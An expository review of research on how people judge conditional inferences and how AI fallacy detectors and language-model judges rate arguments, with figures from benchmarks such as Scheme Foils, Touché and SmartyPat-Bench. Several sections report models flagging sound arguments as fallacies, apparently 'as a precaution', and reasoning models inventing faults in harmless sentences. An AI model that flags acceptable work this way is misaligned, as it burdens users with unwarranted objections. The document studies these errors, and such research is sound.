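Jurors and the people who label arguments for AI developers rarely calculate likelihood ratios. Developers often train AI judges on such labels and then check how well the judges agree with people, as in the comparison of GPT-5-mini's choices with those of 288 people. If people call an argument good because its conclusion sounds likely, a judge that agrees with them perfectly will call it good too. Psychologists have tested for decades what people respond to in the four inferences from a conditional.

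Experiments can show that people accept affirming the consequent (AC) more readily when its conclusion is more probable, but whether they are right to accept it depends on what the experimenter asked and on the probabilities themselves. *Cognitive success*, an article about how to justify standards of reasoning, points out that people depart from probability theory as well as from classical logic, so we can't assume that an inference is sound just because most people make it.

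### Acceptance in the standard task

In the standard task, participants read a conditional and a second premise, assume both are true, and decide whether a conclusion necessarily follows. The material is often abstract, such as "if the letter is A, then the number is 5", so that background knowledge helps little. *Uncertain deduction and conditional reasoning* (Evans, Thompson and Over, 2015) summarises the usual result, which is that people nearly always accept modus ponens (MP), accept modus tollens (MT) less often, and commonly accept AC and denying the antecedent (DA) as well.

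Oaksford and colleagues pooled seven sets of results from experiments that also varied whether each half of the conditional contained the word "not".

| Inference | Accepted when the conclusion contains "not" | Accepted when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| MT | 71% | 38% |
| AC | 75% | 63% |
| DA | 60% | 39% |

The paper gives no pooled figure for MP, and elsewhere it quotes somewhat higher figures for DA, 70% and 46%. Averaged across the two columns, people accepted AC 69% of the time and MT only 54% of the time. Since MT is valid and AC is not, these are poor answers to the question of what necessarily follows.

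The instructions also affect the answers. Many people reject the following argument, even though it is MP, because they doubt the conditional: if the UK builds more nuclear power plants, the environment will be safer; the UK will build more; therefore, the environment will be safer. Telling people to assume the premises reduces the effect of such doubts, though Evans and some of the same colleagues had found in 2010 that only students of higher cognitive ability could set their beliefs aside when told to. Two groups of annotators given different instructions could therefore label the same argument differently, even if both did what the developer asked.

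### Varying the probabilities

Oaksford and colleagues thought that "not" affects whether people accept an inference because it changes how probable the conclusion is. Most animals are not dogs, for example, so a conclusion containing "not" is usually more likely to be true. To test this, they varied the probabilities directly.

In their first experiment, 30 students read about a machine that prints coloured shapes on cards, and rated predictions about the cards from 1 to 7. The average rating for AC was 5.50 when its conclusion was probable beforehand and 4.57 when it was improbable. The corresponding averages were 4.47 and 3.78 for DA, and 5.98 and 5.45 for MT.

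The second experiment used cards with a letter on the front and a number on the back, and conditionals such as "if the letter is S, the number is 5", which had no exceptions in any batch of cards. The 25 participants were told how many cards in every 1,000 had each letter and number, and could look back at these figures. They rated each conclusion on a scale that the researchers scored from −5 (very sure that it can't be drawn) to +5 (very sure that it can). The table gives the ratings from the standard wording of the task, next to probabilities calculated from the card counts.

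| Antecedent | Consequent | AC: before → after | AC rating | DA: before → after | DA rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of cards | 2% | 0.01 → 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 1.88 |
| 1% | 99% | 0.01 → 0.01 | −0.52 | 0.01 → 0.01 | −0.44 |
| 99% | 99.1% | 0.99 → 0.999 | 2.08 | 0.009 → 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.99 → 0.991 | 1.60 | 0.001 → 0.10 | −0.72 |

The AC ratings are in exactly the same order as the final probabilities, and the DA ratings are in nearly the same order. But both sets of ratings are much less extreme than they should be. When an AC conclusion had a probability of 1% based on the cards, the average rating was only slightly below the midpoint.

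The ratings do not follow how much an argument supports its conclusion. In the first batch, AC raises the probability of its conclusion from 0.01 to 0.50, and in the third it raises it from 0.99 to 0.999. People rated the third much higher, although the argument added almost nothing. Their answers were reasonable, because they were asked how sure they were that they could draw the conclusion. But a developer who used such ratings to label the quality of arguments would teach a judge to favour arguments for conclusions that were already likely.

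Oaksford and colleagues also fitted their model to each person's ratings. They took the rate of exceptions from the person's MP rating, then chose values of P(p) and P(q) for each conditional to match the other three ratings as closely as possible. The average fit was very good in all three experiments (R² of 0.93, 0.93 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect), but matching three ratings by adjusting two numbers isn't hard. In a stricter check, they estimated the values from half of the participants and used them to predict the average ratings of the other half. The fit was 0.96 in the first two experiments and 0.84 in the third.

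The fitted probabilities rose with the real ones, as the model requires, but differed greatly from them. In the second experiment, people rated the conclusions as if an antecedent that appeared on 1% of the cards had a probability of about 0.3, and one that appeared on 99% had a probability of only about 0.5.

In the third experiment, the 20 participants were given no probabilities. They judged everyday conditionals, such as "if a person is a politician, then they are privately educated", and afterwards estimated how many people in every 100 are politicians or privately educated. They still preferred AC and MT when the conclusion was probable, but for DA the effect was reliable only after the researchers excluded one conditional. However, their estimates rose and fell with the fitted probabilities for only nine participants, while seven showed no relationship and four showed a negative one.

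The researchers reply that people reason with the probabilities that suit their situation. Donkeys are rare, but someone reasoning about donkeys is probably on a farm, where they are common. This is plausible, but it makes the model harder to test, because we can no longer check the fitted probabilities against what people say they believe.

A small change of wording can greatly change how many people accept an inference. Vance and Oaksford (2021), in *Explaining the Implicit Negations Effect in Conditional Inference*, cite an experiment by Jonathan Evans and Simon Handley with conditionals like "if the letter is not A, then the number is not 2". When the second premise was that the number is not 2, 61% of people accepted the AC conclusion. When the second premise was that the number is 7, only 11% did, although this also implies that the number is not 2.

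Vance and Oaksford explain this by the extra information in the specific premise. In their example, Johnny avoids the train on 83% of his trips to places other than Manchester. Most of those trips are to Dublin, where he never goes by train. On trips to Paris he avoids it only 37.5% of the time. So "he went to Paris" is a much weaker reason to think he didn't take the train than "he didn't go to Manchester". In three experiments, they produced or removed the effect by changing the frequencies people saw in a short learning phase. Responding this way is justified if the frequencies really differ. With arbitrary letters and numbers, it is harder to see what would justify a drop from 61% to 11%.

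### Alternative causes and disabling conditions

Some experiments keep an argument's form fixed and change what people know about its subject. For the conditional "if I turn the key, the car starts", hot-wiring is an alternative cause because it starts the car without the key. A flat battery is a disabling condition because it stops the key from working. In the terms used earlier, an alternative cause raises the background rate and a disabling condition raises the rate of exceptions.

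Suppose someone turns the key on 30% of occasions, and the car starts 95% of the time when they do and 1% of the time when they don't. In the second row of the table, the 1% rises to 20%, and in the third, the 95% falls to 60%.

| | MP | MT | AC | DA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Common alternative cause | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Common disabling condition | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

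Alternative causes mainly weaken the two invalid inferences, AC and DA, while disabling conditions mainly weaken the two valid ones, MP and MT, and people's judgments change in the same way. Ruth Byrne showed in 1989 that people accept AC and DA less often after reading a second conditional that names an alternative cause, and accept MP and MT less often after one that names a further requirement. In 1991 Denise Cummins and colleagues found similar effects without adding a second conditional. They compared conditionals for which people could think of many alternative causes or disabling conditions with ones for which they could think of few.

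A person who refuses to draw the MP conclusion because the battery may be flat has made a mistake if the instructions were to assume that the key always works, but the doubt is sensible for a real car. People who accept AC when they can think of no alternative cause are wrong that the conclusion necessarily follows, but they may well be right about what happened.

Oaksford and Chater note that one alternative cause mentioned in the text can reduce acceptance of AC more than many that people would have to think of themselves. They suggest that people imagine the effects of the cause they have just read about. This is understandable but hard to justify as a response to evidence. An adult who reads about hot-wiring learns nothing new about how often cars start without a key, unless the mention is a hint that it happened. Annotators may therefore mark down an AC inference when the text names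 a rival explanation but accept an equally weak one when it doesn't.

### Degrees of belief checked against probability theory

In more recent experiments, people estimate how probable the premises and the conclusion are. Their answers are coherent if the conclusion's probability lies within the range that the premises allow. Pfeifer and Kleiter worked out this range for each inference. A random guess is more likely to fall within a wide range, so researchers use the range's width as the chance rate. For example, half of all random guesses would fall between 0.4 and 0.9.

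In *New normative standards of conditional reasoning and the dual-source model*, Singmann, Klauer and Over (2014) asked 30 people in Freiburg about everyday conditionals such as "if Greece leaves the Euro then Italy will too". Each person judged one conditional for each inference.

| Inference | Coherent answers | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| MP | 87% | 45% |
| MT | 63% | 65% |
| AC | 60% | 58% |
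| DA | 60% | 46% |

People's answers were reliably better than chance only for modus ponens (MP), unless the researchers also counted answers that missed the range by up to 5 percentage points. In that case, answers for denying the antecedent (DA) were reliably better than chance too.

The premises of AC set no minimum for the probability of its conclusion, so every incoherent AC answer must have been too high. These made up 40% of the AC answers, and they exceeded what any background rate could justify by 18 percentage points on average. The premises of MT set no maximum, so the 37% of MT answers that were incoherent must have been too low, by 17 points on average. Some people may have treated the second premise as certain, despite having just given it a lower probability, which would excuse many of the AC answers. Otherwise, people trusted AC too much and MT too little, even by the standard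 of probability theory.

Evans and colleagues asked 46 Canadian students about 48 conditionals, such as that there will be fewer cases of skin cancer if more people use sunscreen. Half of the students saw the statements laid out as arguments, and the other half rated them separately. In the first group, 62% of answers were coherent, 9 percentage points more than chance. In the second group, 51% were coherent, less than 2 points above chance. Laying out the arguments therefore improved coherence, but only modestly.

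In the group that saw arguments, MP, AC and DA were above chance, while MT was below it. Singmann and colleagues had not found AC to be above chance. Evans and colleagues suggest that differences in the materials may explain this. They also collected about 1,100 judgments of AC, compared with 30 in Freiburg, so their experiment could detect a much smaller advantage over chance.

The students also underestimated the probability of statements containing "not". On average they gave an event a probability of 0.52 and its negation 0.39, which add up to 0.91 instead of 1. This affects both MT and DA, whose second premise and conclusion are usually negations. But it can't fully explain the poor results with MT, because results with DA were better, and the researchers say they can't explain the difference.

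Cruz, Baratgin and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian reasoning with ifs and ands and ors*, tested simpler arguments with a single premise, or with two premises, neither of them a conditional. For example, someone who is sure that their bicycle is outside their flat in Paris should be at least as sure that it is either there or in Timbuktu, but they shouldn't be at all sure that if it isn't there, it's in Timbuktu. The 871 people in the online experiment did better than chance on both these types of argument, and this time it made no difference whether the researchers laid them out as arguments.

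In a second experiment, 48 students in France read a description of Linda, who sounds like a feminist and not at all like a banker. Many rated "Linda is a feminist and a banker" as more probable than "Linda is a banker", even when the second statement was presented as a conclusion from the first. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. Although the inference is one of the simplest valid ones, the students' answers were coherent less often than chance would predict.

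In *Précis of Bayesian Rationality*, Oaksford and Chater accept that people are typically poor at numerical reasoning about probability, and claim only that human thought is sensitive to qualitative patterns of probability. The evidence fits this claim fairly well. It gives a developer some reason to trust people's judgments of which of two AC arguments has the likelier conclusion, but much less reason to trust the probabilities they assign to either conclusion.

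### Mental models and the dual-source model

Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models explains many of these judgments without probabilities. On this theory, people reason by imagining the possibilities that the premises allow. "If it has rained, the ground is wet" allows rain with wet ground, no rain with wet ground, and no rain with dry ground. Anyone who keeps all three in mind will judge the four inferences correctly. But people tend to start with only rain and wet ground, and if they stop there, both MP and AC seem to follow. MT takes more effort because they also have to imagine the dry ground. Mentioning sprinklers makes people think of wet ground without rain, and they then stop accepting AC and DA.

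This is an attractive explanation of people's mistakes, and it accounts for the gap between MP and MT without any extra assumption. It has more trouble with the four batches of cards in the table above, where the ratings differed even though every batch allows the same three possibilities. In 1999 Johnson-Laird and colleagues proposed that people can attach probabilities to the possibilities they imagine. Oaksford and colleagues object that the probabilities would then explain the ratings, rather than the possibilities. But their own model describes only which probabilities people's answers match, not how people arrive at those answers, so imagining possibilities and weighing them could be part of how they do it.

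The dual-source model, which Karl Christoph Klauer and colleagues proposed in 2010, combines form and background knowledge. One reason for it was a finding that people are more confident of q when they read "if p then q" along with p than when they read p alone, even if they already know how p and q are related. The model uses three numbers:

- k, how probable the conclusion is given the person's background knowledge
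- f, how strongly the person feels that an argument of this form warrants its conclusion
- w, the weight that the person gives to form

The formula that Singmann and colleagues give simplifies to

judged probability = k + w × f × (1 − k)

So an argument's form moves the judged probability part of the way from what the person already thinks toward certainty. Suppose k is 0.6 and w is 0.3. The judged probability is then 0.71 for MP if its f is 0.9, and 0.66 for AC if its f is 0.5. The form of AC also raises the judged probability because f measures how valid an argument seems to the person, and AC seems fairly valid to many people.

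Singmann and colleagues estimated f from a separate task with abstract letters and numbers. The best-fitting weight was above zero for 81% of participants and averaged 0.31 among them. However, the model did no better than one that ignored form and instead adjusted each person's estimates of the background rate. Oaksford and Chater cite a later comparison in which a model with a logical component accounted for 86% of the variation in people's judgments, against 80% for purely Bayesian models. They suggest that people may be responding to the reliability of MP and MT, in Eva and Hartmann's sense that evidence for the premises always supports the conclusion. If so, people would favour valid forms for a good probabilistic reason. We can't tell from the 6-point difference which explanation is right.

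People may also be responding to more superficial features of the arguments. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* found that people judging believability treated certain invalid arguments much as they treated valid ones. It attributes this to matches between the statements in the premises and the conclusion, but allows that the arguments people favoured may have been inductively stronger. *From Is to Ought*, an editorial, describes an analysis by Trippas and colleagues in which whether an inference was affirming (MP and AC) or denying (MT and DA) explained people's judgments better than whether it was valid. Singmann and David Kellen disputed the analysis's method.

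### The gap between modus ponens and modus tollens

Oaksford, Chater and Larkin's original model has a known difficulty with MT. If a conditional has no exceptions, both valid inferences should have a probability of 1, but people accept MP more readily. Allowing exceptions doesn't necessarily help. With e as the rate of exceptions, the formulas for the two inferences amount to

MP = 1 − e

MT = 1 − e × P(p) / P(not-q)

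MT is therefore weaker than MP only if P(p) and P(q) add up to more than 1. When p and q are both rare, MT should be the stronger of the two. In the third experiment, participants estimated that the antecedents of two of the conditionals applied about 7% of the time and the consequents about 10%. They still gave MP an average rating of 2.90 and MT 1.70. The model could fit these ratings only by assigning the antecedents and consequents probabilities of 0.54 and 0.64.

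Oaksford and Chater reply that the second premise of MT can make people doubt the conditional. If a friend mentions that the car didn't start this morning, we assume that somebody turned the key and the car failed, since otherwise the friend would have had no reason to mention it. We then trust the conditional less, instead of concluding that nobody turned the key. In the table of car examples, lowering the probability that the key works from 0.95 to 0.60 lowers MT from 0.98 to 0.85. Hearing that somebody turned the key doesn't raise this doubt, so MP stays at 0.95.

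This revision makes the model fit better, and in the conversation with the friend it also seems to be the right way to reason. It is less convincing when the second premise comes from a source that would have reported it anyway, such as an automatic log of whether the car is running. Oaksford and Chater acknowledge that the usual Bayesian rules can't determine how far to lower the conditional's probability, because they hold it fixed. Like Eva and Hartmann, they favour choosing the new probabilities that differ least from the old ones.

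The reply also doesn't explain the results for the cards with letters and numbers, where the participants knew that there were no exceptions. The difficulty there seems to have been the word "not". With the standard wording, the average rating was 4.21 for MP and 2.84 for MT. When the researchers wrote "8" instead of "not 5", on cards that could only have one or the other, the averages were 4.41 and 3.89, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. People who reject MT because a negation confused them are making a mistake, but people who reject it because of what the friend said about the car may be right. Both groups would give the label "bad argument", so a developer has to ask annotators for their reasons to tell them apart.

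## When AI judges flag sound arguments

Developers also rely on human labels to test a judge. For a fallacy detector, they usually measure false alarms on the passages that a benchmark labels "valid" or "none". The false alarm rate can be low merely because these passages look nothing like fallacies. For example, a detector that flagged every mention of an expert would do well if no acceptable passage in the test mentioned one.

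A benchmark can test whether a detector distinguishes good appeals to expert opinion from bad ones only if it includes scheme-matched arguments, which use the same scheme as a fallacy but answer the scheme's critical question. Singh and colleagues found almost no such arguments in the valid classes of four benchmarks. When they created some, a classifier that had seemed to raise few false alarms flagged more than half of them as fallacies.

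### What benchmarks count as valid

Two annotators sorted 183 passages that the four benchmarks label as valid or "none". CoCoLoFa contains comments on news articles, a second benchmark contains Reddit comments, Argotario comes from a game about argumentation, and MAFALDA contains texts that experts annotated.

| Benchmark | Scheme-matched argument | Other argument | Not an argument |
|---|---|---|---|
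| CoCoLoFa | 1 | 28 | 1 |
| Reddit | 1 | 17 | 12 |
| MAFALDA | 1 | 29 | 33 |
| Argotario | 0 | 21 | 39 |
| Total | 3 | 95 | 85 |

Nearly half of the passages were fragments, questions, off-topic remarks or other text that made no argument. Most of the rest used patterns of reasoning that didn't correspond to any fallacy in the benchmark. The annotators agreed on 86.3% of the passages, but much less often on which ones were scheme-matched, so the total of 3 is rough. Still, scheme-matched arguments seem hard to find, because even when the researchers picked 25 promising candidates by hand, the annotators confirmed only 10.

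The cause is how people build these datasets. They collect fallacies type by type, and the valid class is whatever remains, such as comments by crowd workers who were asked not to commit a fallacy. Writers who are asked to commit a fallacy also sometimes produce a good argument instead. CoCoLoFa reports that 12 of 237 comments were "fallacy-like but valid" for this reason. Any such comment that keeps its fallacy label trains a classifier to flag sound arguments.

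Other datasets have no label for an acceptable argument. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combines 46 tasks to test language models on argumentation. One of its fallacy tasks uses a 2022 dataset whose 13 labels are all fallacies, so a model that labels every argument a fallacy can still get a perfect score on that task.

### Writing the missing arguments

In 2023, Ramon Ruiz-Dolz and John Lawrence wrote one good and one fallacious argument for each of seven argument schemes, and found that models struggled to tell them apart. Singh and colleagues ran a similar but much larger study. They started from comments containing one of eight fallacies: false dilemmas, hasty generalisations, slippery slopes, and appeals to authority, the majority, nature, tradition and worse problems. For each comment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote two new arguments on the same topic, with a similar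 length and casual style.

- The scheme-matched argument reaches the same conclusion by the same scheme, but answers the critical question. If the original comment cites a talk-show host on climate change, the new one might cite a climatologist.
- The wrong-scheme argument is also meant to be acceptable, but uses the scheme of one of the other seven fallacies. On climate change, it might generalise from a large sample of weather stations.

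The second kind of argument is a control. If a classifier simply has trouble with machine-written text or careful arguments, it should flag both kinds and be equally likely to label either with the original fallacy. If it responds to the argument's scheme, it should label the first argument an appeal to authority and the second a hasty generalisation.

Another model, DeepSeek-V3, checked the results and discarded some, such as arguments that had drifted to a different scheme. This left 655 scheme-matched and 738 wrong-scheme arguments based on CoCoLoFa, and 776 of both kinds based on the Reddit comments. The researchers released them as Scheme Foils.

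People often make an inductive argument sound by claiming less, for example by saying that it has probably rained rather than that it must have. The instructions to Gemini leave out this important kind of sound argument. To repair a hasty generalisation, Gemini had to supply a better sample, and it was told not to weaken the conclusion with words like "might" or "could". A judge could therefore accept every argument in Scheme Foils and still flag one that is sound because it claims less.

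### False alarms on scheme-matched arguments

The main classifier was ModernBERT, a small language model that the researchers trained on labelled examples. They also tested three general-purpose models without training them for the task: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B. These three had to choose one of the eight fallacies or "none" without reasoning first.

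| Detector | Flagged in the benchmark's valid class | Flagged among scheme-matched arguments |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, CoCoLoFa | 16.6% | 58.9% |
| ModernBERT, Reddit | 5.7% | 62.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |

The CoCoLoFa classifier mostly labeled arguments by their scheme. It labeled 85.9% of wrong-scheme arguments as the fallacy whose scheme they used, and only 0.4% as the original fallacy. It gave scheme-matched arguments the original fallacy's label about 41 percentage points more often than it gave wrong-scheme arguments that label. Topic can't explain this difference, because both kinds of argument have the same topics.

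The two kinds differ in more than their scheme, however. ModernBERT flagged 93.5% of the wrong-scheme arguments, compared with 58.9% of the scheme-matched ones. Some of those flags were correct, since people who checked a sample judged only 77.5% of the wrong-scheme arguments acceptable. But even if ModernBERT flagged every unacceptable one, it must also have flagged about 92% of the acceptable ones. The prompts may explain the difference. For wrong-scheme arguments, Gemini had to check that a reader would recognise the new pattern, whereas for scheme-matched arguments it only had to write like an ordinary commenter. The wrong-scheme arguments therefore probably display their schemes more conspicuously, making them easier for a scheme recogniser to flag.

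Three volunteers checked a sample of 72 scheme-matched arguments, and a majority judged 67 of them acceptable. Their task was easier than the detectors' because only the volunteers could see the scheme and its critical question. ModernBERT flagged 30 of the 53 confirmed arguments from CoCoLoFa (56.6%), so the high rate is not due to bad arguments that DeepSeek missed.

ModernBERT also flagged scheme-matched arguments written by people, so Gemini's style doesn't fully explain the flags. The annotators had found 13 such arguments in the original benchmarks, including the 10 from the hand-picked candidates. ModernBERT flagged 7 of the 13, compared with 21 of 110 other arguments and 5 of 85 passages that weren't arguments. With only 13 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 29% to 77%. One of the seven cited the scientific consensus on climate change, which ModernBERT labelled an appeal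 to the majority.

Singh and colleagues warn against treating 58.9% as the rate users of a real detector would see, because it depends on how Gemini wrote the arguments as well as on the classifier. They have not tested whether adding scheme-matched arguments to the training data would reduce false alarms.

### A benchmark with harder negatives

The researchers' method works as an audit of any fallacy benchmark, in five steps.

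1. Match each fallacy type to its scheme and critical question.
2. Sample the valid class and count the scheme-matched arguments.
3. If there are few, write more, keeping topic, length and style similar.
4. Check that the new arguments keep the scheme and the conclusion, using a judge from a different model family than the writer.
5. Compare the false-alarm rates on the old and new arguments, and use wrong-scheme arguments to test whether the scheme explains the difference.

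They also applied the audit's measurements to a benchmark whose creators had already tried to include difficult cases. The benchmark comes from Touché, a series of competitions in the computer analysis of arguments. According to *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), the organisers took all the acceptable arguments from Reddit and selected each one because its reasoning resembles a particular fallacy, as a legitimate appeal to an authority resembles a fallacious one.

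ModernBERT, trained on CoCoLoFa, flagged 26.2% of Touché's 473 acceptable arguments, compared with 16.3% of the ordinary valid class from Reddit and 42.9% of the scheme-matched arguments based on Reddit comments. So Touché's selection makes the test harder, though less so than writing new arguments to answer the critical question. When ModernBERT flagged one of Touché's arguments, its predicted fallacy matched the one the argument was supposed to resemble only 15.1% of the time, close to the 12.5% expected from random guessing among eight types. Either the arguments often don't closely resemble those fallacies, or something other than the scheme causes most of these false alarms.

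The official results of Touché (2026) give the share of fallacious arguments and the share of acceptable arguments that each competing system identified correctly. Subtracting these shares from 100% gives the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, respectively.

| System | Rank | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| llm-court-01 | 1 | 16.9% | 21.7% |
| st1-base | 2 | 12.7% | 36.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 3 | 19.5% | 33.0% |
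| Gemma 4 31B | 4 | 17.8% | 34.8% |
| A system from the team "ooooooo" | 10 | 55.1% | 7.8% |
| Organisers' language-model baseline | 12 | 77.1% | 22.6% |

The organisers' baseline flagged 77.4% of the fallacies and 77.1% of the acceptable arguments, so its rulings were almost uninformative. The better systems did distinguish the two, but each missed at least a fifth of the fallacies. Differences of a few percentage points between the top systems mean little, because the published rates are consistent with a test set of only 115 fallacious and 118 acceptable arguments.

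Some teams reported much better scores on a second version of the same texts. According to the guidelines for participants (Touché, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote each text to make its scheme, and any fallacy, more explicit. In one example, the rewritten version of a complaint about two unreliable Hondas adds that two cars are all the proof anyone needs. The best system had a false-alarm rate of 5.1% on the rewritten texts. But even a simple model based on word frequencies had a macro F1 score (which combines precision and recall for both classes) of 0.875 on these texts, compared with 0.807 for the best system on the ordinary texts. The rewriting evidently reveals many of the answers, so only the results on the ordinary texts are a useful guide to how a judge would perform.

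### How the question changes the ruling

The increase for the two Claude models depends on the question they were asked. When the researchers replaced the list of fallacies with a yes-or-no question about whether the argument commits a logical fallacy, the models flagged scheme-matched arguments less often than arguments in the benchmark's valid class.

| Model | Difference when choosing a fallacy or "none" | Difference when answering yes or no |
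|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +13.5 points | −7.7 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +12.6 points | −33.2 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +0.5 points | −25.6 points |

Each difference is the rate on scheme-matched arguments minus the rate on the valid class. The gap reversed for the Claude models. Qwen started with almost no gap and ended with a large one in the opposite direction.

Singh and colleagues explain that a model that has to name a fallacy can't easily find one for a comment that uses none of the eight schemes. A model that answers a yes-or-no question can flag the comment for any fault. Some of those flags may be correct, because a comment in the valid class could contain a personal attack, which isn't one of CoCoLoFa's eight types. Comparing the two rates therefore doesn't clearly show how many false alarms a yes-or-no judge would raise.

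The researchers put more weight on the fallacy names that the models chose, which followed the argument's scheme in all three models. But this match doesn't show that the scheme caused the mistake, because a model that wrongly calls a good appeal to an expert a fallacy would naturally name it "appeal to authority". There is still good evidence that ModernBERT confuses using a scheme with misusing it, since its false alarms rise steeply on constructed arguments and probably on natural ones too. The evidence about the general-purpose models is much weaker.

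An earlier paper by the same first author, *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Singh, 2026), shows how much wording alone can change a judge's false-alarm rate. It uses 150 acceptable and 150 fallacious arguments, collected mostly from Reddit. About 60% of the acceptable ones contained phrases such as "experts say" or "therefore", which a poor detector might associate with fallacies. Two of Meta's open-weight models judged the arguments under three prompts.

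| Prompt | False alarms, Llama-3.1-8B | False alarms, Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Choose "valid" or "fallacy", each with a short definition | 9.3% | 18.7% |
| Four worked examples | 20.7% | 34.0% |
| "Does this argument have a logical fallacy?" | 54.0% | 74.0% |

Neither model missed more than 2% of the fallacies under any prompt, so the prompts that produced more false alarms caught almost no additional fallacies. Singh suggests that the models flag arguments as a precaution unless told otherwise. The wording may also matter, since the third prompt mentions only fallacies, while the first offers "valid" as an equal alternative and defines it. The larger model did worse than the smaller one under every prompt.

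### Training on pairs of arguments

Singh also tried to reduce false alarms by changing the training data. He had GPT-4 write 703 pairs of arguments, each with an acceptable version and a fallacious one meant to keep the same topic, structure and most of the wording. A classifier that relies on words like "therefore" will get one argument in such a pair wrong, so training on the pairs should push it to rely on other features. Singh added them to CoCoLoFa and trained DeBERTa-v3-large, a classifier of the same general kind as ModernBERT, on the combined data.

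| Training data | False alarms | Misses | Score on CoCoLoFa's own test (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoLoFa only | 64.0% | 16.0% | 86.2% |
| CoCoLoFa and three copies of each pair | 26.7% | 4.7% | 86.6% |

Both kinds of error fell sharply on the 300 arguments, but the score on the benchmark's own test barely changed. A developer who looked only at that score would have had no reason to prefer the second classifier. This fits Singh and colleagues' view that the usual valid class tests the wrong thing, although it isn't independent support.

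The classifier trained only on CoCoLoFa also caught about 87% of the fallacies in the benchmark's own test. ModernBERT flagged 58.9% of the scheme-matched arguments. If it catches a similar share of real fallacies to that classifier, it has some ability to judge whether an argument uses its scheme correctly, though far too little to be reliable.

The improved classifier still mislabelled legitimate concerns about who had funded research as personal attacks, and it flagged slippery slope arguments that were supported by evidence. The first error would matter for the specialist paid by the manufacturer, because learning about the payments should lower our confidence in the treatment.

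The size of the improvement is uncertain because Singh trained each version only once, and results can vary between training runs. Some of the pairs may also contain an unintended clue. In one, the acceptable argument is that someone who hasn't eaten for 12 hours is probably hungry, while the fallacious one is that the person must be a terrible guitar player. The second conclusion is irrelevant to the premise, but it also says "must" where the first says "probably". A classifier could learn from such pairs to trust cautious wording, which would sometimes be right and sometimes lead it to accept a bad argument.

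### Reasoning models and formal rules

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Socrates or Smartypants*, found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, raised more false alarms than other models. Their SmartyPat-Bench contains 502 joke questions from a Reddit forum for bad science, such as why meteors always land in craters. They mixed these with 502 sound sentences from the web and asked nine models which ones contained a logical error.

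All nine models missed very few of the jokes but flagged many of the sound sentences. The reasoning models (DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 with extended thinking) tended to raise more false alarms than non-reasoning models such as DeepSeek V3 and Grok-2. The other four were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.7 without extended thinking. In one case, Claude 3.7 objected that advising a beginner to start with a flat board was too general a rule.

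Xu and colleagues attribute this to overanalysis. But in their prompt, they introduced the material as "sentences with logical errors" before asking whether each sentence had one. A model that follows instructions carefully would then look for an error, and one that reasons for longer would probably find more. The sound sentences were also ordinary web text, so they test whether a model invents faults in harmless statements, not whether it can recognise a good argument that resembles a fallacy.

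*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) studies a different way of being too strict. Its test has 200 short inferences, 20 for each of ten patterns. Gemini 3 Flash generated candidates from a few seed examples, and annotators with expertise in logic selected the most representative ones for each pattern. The researchers classified each pattern by whether it is valid in standard logic and whether people generally accept it in everyday reasoning. Modus ponens and modus tollens meet both standards, but six of the patterns meet only one. The table gives an example of each main kind, two of which also have a version about what might be the case.

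| Inference | Valid in standard logic? | Acceptable in everyday reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 isn't 5, so if it is 5, there's a blue car outside | Yes | No |
| You must tell the truth, so you must tell the truth or lie | Yes | No |
| You may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake | No | Yes |
| You may take the train, so you may also not take it | No | Yes |

The reasoning models were two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss and the thinking versions of OLMo 3.1 and Qwen3. They answered almost perfectly where the two standards agreed, but where the standards disagreed they often followed formal logic and almost always accepted the inference about the blue car. When prompted to reason step by step, the ordinary versions of OLMo 3.1 and Qwen3 often matched everyday judgments better than the thinking versions did. All seven models, including Llama 3.3 70B, matched everyday judgments less than half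 the time on three of the six patterns.

Telling the models which standard to use helped only partly. Ozeki and colleagues measured formalist bias as the rate of agreement with formal logic minus the rate of agreement with everyday judgment, on the patterns where the two disagree. The scale runs from +1 for always agreeing with formal logic to −1 for always agreeing with everyday judgment. When told to consider plausibility, relevance and common sense, every model moved towards everyday judgment. But the two gpt-oss models stayed close to zero, and no model went below about −0.65. A model at −0.65 that always answers yes or no still follows formal logic in roughly one of these cases in six. Instructions to follow formal logic worked much better. When told to work out first whether the inference was formally valid and then to assess its acceptability, the models mostly returned to their default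 behaviour.

Whether this counts as an error depends on the task. The basic prompt asked if the conclusion follows from the premises, and a logic teacher would accept "yes" for the blue car. The results are a concern for someone who wants an AI to judge everyday arguments and expects to get that by adding a sentence to the prompt.

None of the six patterns is affirming the consequent (AC) or denying the antecedent (DA), so this is only indirect evidence about how models would rule on AC and DA. The permission example is the closest to them. A listener infers that the train is optional because a speaker who meant it was compulsory would have said so. Listeners use similar reasoning to hear "if you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars" as "only if", and a model that ignores the first inference may also ignore the second. But the inference from wet ground to rain depends on how often sprinklers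 run, and nothing comparable varies in these 200 items.

### Testing judges on the two invalid forms

SmartyPat-Bench includes affirming the consequent, which it calls "improper transposition", and denying the antecedent, which it calls "inverse error". Xu and colleagues wrote formal rules that define each fallacy and used them to generate 20 examples of each. The rule for affirming the consequent uses Aristotle's example of inferring rain from wet ground, and classifies the inference as fallacious if an independent cause, such as a sprinkler, can also wet the ground.

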